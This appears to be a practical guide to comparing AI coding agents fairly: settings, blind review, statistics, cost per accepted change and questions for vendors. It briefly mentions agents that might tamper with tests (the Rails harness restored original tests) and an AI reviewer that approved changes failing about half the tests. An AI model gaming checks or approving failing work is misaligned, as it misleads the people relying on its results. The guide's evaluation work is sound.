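Before the first run, the team should fix the model, reasoning effort, product version, permissions, and time and spending limits. Kryukov and Petrov show how much reasoning effort alone can matter. They gave 11 models 20 feature requests for an application called Fizzy, three times each, at default and maximum effort:

| Model | Success at default | Success at maximum | Cost of 60 runs |
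|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 53% | $150 → $398 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 27% | $1.69 → $29 |

A comparison of Astra at maximum with Fable at default would therefore mix differences between the agents with differences between their settings. Choosing settings with the same name doesn't solve this, because the maximum setting made OpenAI's models use roughly three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step, but made Gemini use only 3% more. Giving both agents the same limit on spending or time is easier to defend.

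Vendors often offer to help with a trial. If one vendor's engineers tune the prompts and project instructions while the other agent runs with its defaults, the trial partly measures the engineers' work. Both vendors could get the same number of hours to tune their agents on practice tasks that don't count, or neither could take part. Fullscript ran models from three companies in Claude Code and acknowledges that a harness tuned for Claude may have disadvantaged the other two companies' models.

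Each task needs more than one run because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. The Rails Foundation's *Rails is built for AI* averages the runs of each task, then averages across tasks, so that every task has equal weight. If money is short, extra tasks usually help more than extra repeats. Since reviewing every run may take too long, the team can pick one run per task at random for human review and use automatic tests on the rest. Picking the best run instead would make both agents look better than they are, especially the less consistent one.

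### Reviewing blind and recording human time

Reviewers should not know which agent wrote a change, so somebody has to remove the agents' names from branches, commit messages and descriptions, and shuffle the order of the changes. The second solution to a problem is quicker to review than the first, so each agent's solution should come first equally often.

Some of the changes should be human-written, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Without this baseline, a team can't tell whether a low acceptance rate is due to a weak agent or strict reviewers.

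The team also needs to define "accepted" in advance, because an agent can open a pull request and pass the tests without finishing the change. The definition matters most for large requests. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) introduced *PACE-Bench*, which has 43 production tasks written as product requirements, with 750 separate acceptance points. The best of 11 configurations delivered every requirement on only six tasks (14.0%). A team that accepted nearly complete work would get a much higher figure from the same patches.

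Replacing human reviewers with an AI model is risky. In *Token Price Is the Wrong Number* (velimattiv, 2026), an engineer at a consultancy describes checking an AI reviewer against 38 unit tests the team already had. The reviewer approved a change by GPT-5.5 that passed 18 of the 38 tests and one by Claude Sonnet that passed 16. Rounds of review and correction hardly changed the number of tests passed.

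People should use a timer whenever they write instructions, answer the agent's questions, or review and fix its work. METR's 2025 trial showed that developers relying on memory can badly misjudge how long their work took. The agent's running time should go in a separate column.

### A comparison on 40 tasks

Suppose a team has followed these steps with two agents, and a reviewer has judged one run per task. The numbers are invented.

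| | B accepted | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| **A rejected** | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total** | 21 | 19 | 40 |

A succeeds on 67.5% of the tasks and B on 52.5%. The 28 tasks on which they had the same result can't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 12. The standard method is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for language models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, gives the exact version for small samples. If the agents were equally good, each of the 12 tasks would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, is

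p = 2 × [C(12, 9) + C(12, 10) + C(12, 11) + C(12, 12)] / 2¹² = 2 × 299 / 4,096 ≈ 0.15

Equally good agents would therefore produce a gap like this about 15% of the time, well above the usual 5% threshold. That doesn't mean that the agents are equal, or that A has an 85% chance of being better. The 15-point lead has a 95% margin of about 16 points, so the data fit anything from a tie to a lead of about 30 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would have widened the margin to 21 points, because it ignores that both agents did the same tasks.

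The table shows what happens if the team adds tasks and the pattern continues. The last column assumes that A has a true chance of three in four of winning a task on which the agents differ.

| Tasks | Tasks won by only A and only B | p | Margin on the 15-point lead | Chance of p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 and 3 | 0.15 | 16 points | 39% |
| 80 | 18 and 6 | 0.02 | 12 points | 61% |
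| 120 | 27 and 9 | 0.004 | 9 points | 83% |

Even if A is as good as it looks, a 40-task trial will usually fail to confirm it. More tasks narrow the margin of error, but they may also shrink A's lead, since A could have been lucky on the first 40. The team should choose the number of tasks beforehand, because if it keeps adding tasks and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will too often find a difference that isn't there.

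The p-value also depends on how many tasks the agents differ on. If A alone had solved six tasks and B alone none, the lead would still be 15 points, but p would be 0.03.

The same test works on published results. Fullscript ran one Claude model in two harnesses on 36 tasks. Pi, a minimal harness, solved 22, and Claude Code solved 18. The two had the same result on 30 tasks, so Pi must have won five of the other six and Claude Code one. The test gives a p-value of about 0.22, so the evidence that Pi is better is weak despite its 11-point lead.

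The exact test needs a single pass or fail per task. If the team has several runs of each task, it can average each agent's results on each task and compare the averages with a paired *t*-test. It shouldn't count three runs of one task as three tasks.

### Cost per accepted change

A decision between agents usually depends on money as well as success:

cost per accepted change = (agent fees + cost of review and rework time) / accepted changes

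The top line includes the tasks the reviewer rejected, because the company paid for those too. Suppose review and rework take 30 minutes per task at $100 an hour, or $50 per task, and A charges $6 per task while B charges $2.

- A: 40 × ($6 + $50) / 27 = $2,240 / 27 ≈ $83
- B: 40 × ($2 + $50) / 21 = $2,080 / 21 ≈ $99

B costs about $4 in fees per accepted change, against $9 for A. But B's failures take up enough of reviewers' time to outweigh its lower price. B would rank above A if review and rework took less than about seven minutes per task.

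Because A's lead is uncertain, the cost comparison is too. If each agent had succeeded on 24 tasks, A would cost $93 per accepted change and B $87. The formula also omits the cost of completing the rejected tasks, 13 for A and 19 for B, and of fixing any defects that appear after the merge.

velimattiv published the closest real equivalent, for a single login feature. The total cost to an approved change ranged from about $7 to $70 across 23 combinations of model, harness and review style. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote its code for $1.42 but needed five rounds with the AI reviewer, which cost $16.78. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code wrote its code for $8.68 and needed one round, for a total of $11.99. These figures include no human time, and most combinations ran only once. By velimattiv's own account, most of the striking early results did not survive a second run.

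### The Rails project's test

The Rails Foundation hired the software company Evil Martians to compare models on Ruby on Rails work. In the August 2026 test by Kryukov and Petrov, eight models each attempted 21 small tasks in an existing application, Writebook. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 63 runs per model. The tasks read like ordinary bug reports and feature requests. All models used the same simple harness and limits, and hidden tests checked the application's behavior.

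Claude Opus 5 passed 58 of its 63 runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 46. Luna's runs cost 91 cents in total, and Opus's cost about 132 times as much. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spent 30 minutes reviewing each run and accepted exactly the changes that passed, each accepted change would cost about $69 with Luna and $56 with Opus. Luna would be cheaper only if each review took less than about four minutes, which is possible for changes this small.

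The 63 runs give less information than 63 separate tasks would. Every model solved six of the 21 tasks in all three runs, so the ranking depends on the other 15. Claude Fable 5 failed all three runs of one task that was worded like a security report, which lowered its score by almost five points. A company with no security work could reasonably ignore that loss. By September, Kryukov and Petrov had two models tied at 58, and both had failed the same task. They said the small tasks were leaving little room for scores to improve.

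Results on small tasks were a poor guide to larger ones. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 92% of the runs in Writebook but only 32% of those on feature requests in Fizzy. The larger tasks also exposed a grading mistake. The harness restored the application's original tests before grading, to stop agents from tampering with them. That works for a bug fix, but a new feature often requires changes to old tests. Some complete features therefore scored zero, so Kryukov and Petrov regraded every run.

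The project has published its tasks, runs and harness, which Kryukov and Petrov say teams can use for their own tasks. Medeiros points out that the scores measure how agents perform on Writebook, not on the reader's application. The scores also come from automatic tests, without review by a maintainer.

### Company tests on private code

Companies have run similar tests on code that outsiders can't see. All of these date from 2026.

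| Test | Tasks | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Not stated | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.8 87%, Claude Sonnet 5 81% |
| Fullscript, first comparison | 36 | One per task and model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 22, Opus 4.8 21, Haiku 4.5 16 |
| Warp | 30 | Not stated | Agent cost per pull request fell from about $80 to $30 |
| Specific Labs | 10 | 640 over eight configurations | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led with 38.8% |

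Gaba and colleagues followed much of the procedure. They checked each task by hand, held back the tests, and cut off the project's history after some scores looked too good. Opus 4.8 cost $1.94 a task and Sonnet 5 cost $2.09, even though Sonnet was cheaper per token. The open-weight model GLM 5.2, which they call statistically tied with Opus, cost $1.28. The six-point gap between Opus and Sonnet is hard to judge without knowing the number of tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin of error on that gap could be about 10 points. Databricks also has an interest in the findings, since the article promotes the company's tools for switching between models.

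Fullscript acknowledges that chance affects its results. In a second comparison, with add-on skills switched off, Opus solved 26 tasks and Sonnet 24, reversing their order. Fullscript still made Sonnet its default, which is sensible because the choice rests on Sonnet costing less than half as much as Opus rather than on its earlier one-task lead.

Warp spent $2,130.57 on a benchmark of past work, using a benchmarking tool that it sells. Its own agent picked the tasks from earlier agent runs, so the set left out work nobody had given to an agent. An AI judge scored the results. The fall from $80 to $30 came after Warp ran an earlier, smaller benchmark and switched its main model to Grok 4.6. Warp says the share of pull requests it merged stayed constant. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, easier work could explain part of the fall, and the figures apparently exclude reviewers'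 time.

For the test in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from several companies. Each configuration ran all ten tasks eight times, which gives a good estimate of its results on those tasks but a poor one for other work. The top score was less than half of what Opus scored at Databricks. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show how the models compare, but it does show that one company's result may be a poor guide for another.

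### Questions to put to a vendor

1. Which product version, model and reasoning setting produced the score, and when?
2. Can we buy that exact configuration, or might the product send our work to a cheaper model?
3. Which version and part of the benchmark did you use, and which tasks did you leave out?
4. How large are the changes, and how many hints do the instructions contain? (*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) recommends checking both before interpreting a score.)
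5. What were the limits on time, tokens, spending and memory?
6. How many solutions did the agent write per task, and how did it choose one?
7. Is the score an average of all runs, or the best of several runs or settings?
8. What is the margin of error, and does it cover the choice of tasks?
9. What faults have auditors found in the tests, and what is your score without the faulty tasks?
10. Could the agent reach the internet or the project's later history, and who checked the logs?
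11. Were the solutions public before the model's training ended?
12. If you claim a lead, did both agents have the same model, limits and machine, and who set up the competitor's agent?
13. Who ran the test, who owns the benchmark, and can an outsider repeat the result?
14. Will you show us the patches and logs, including the failures?
15. How many of the passing changes would a maintainer accept, and did the reviewers know who wrote them?
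16. What does an accepted change cost, including review and rework?
17. If you claim a time saving, who measured how long the work takes without the agent?
18. Will you let us test the product on tasks that we choose, without your engineers tuning it?
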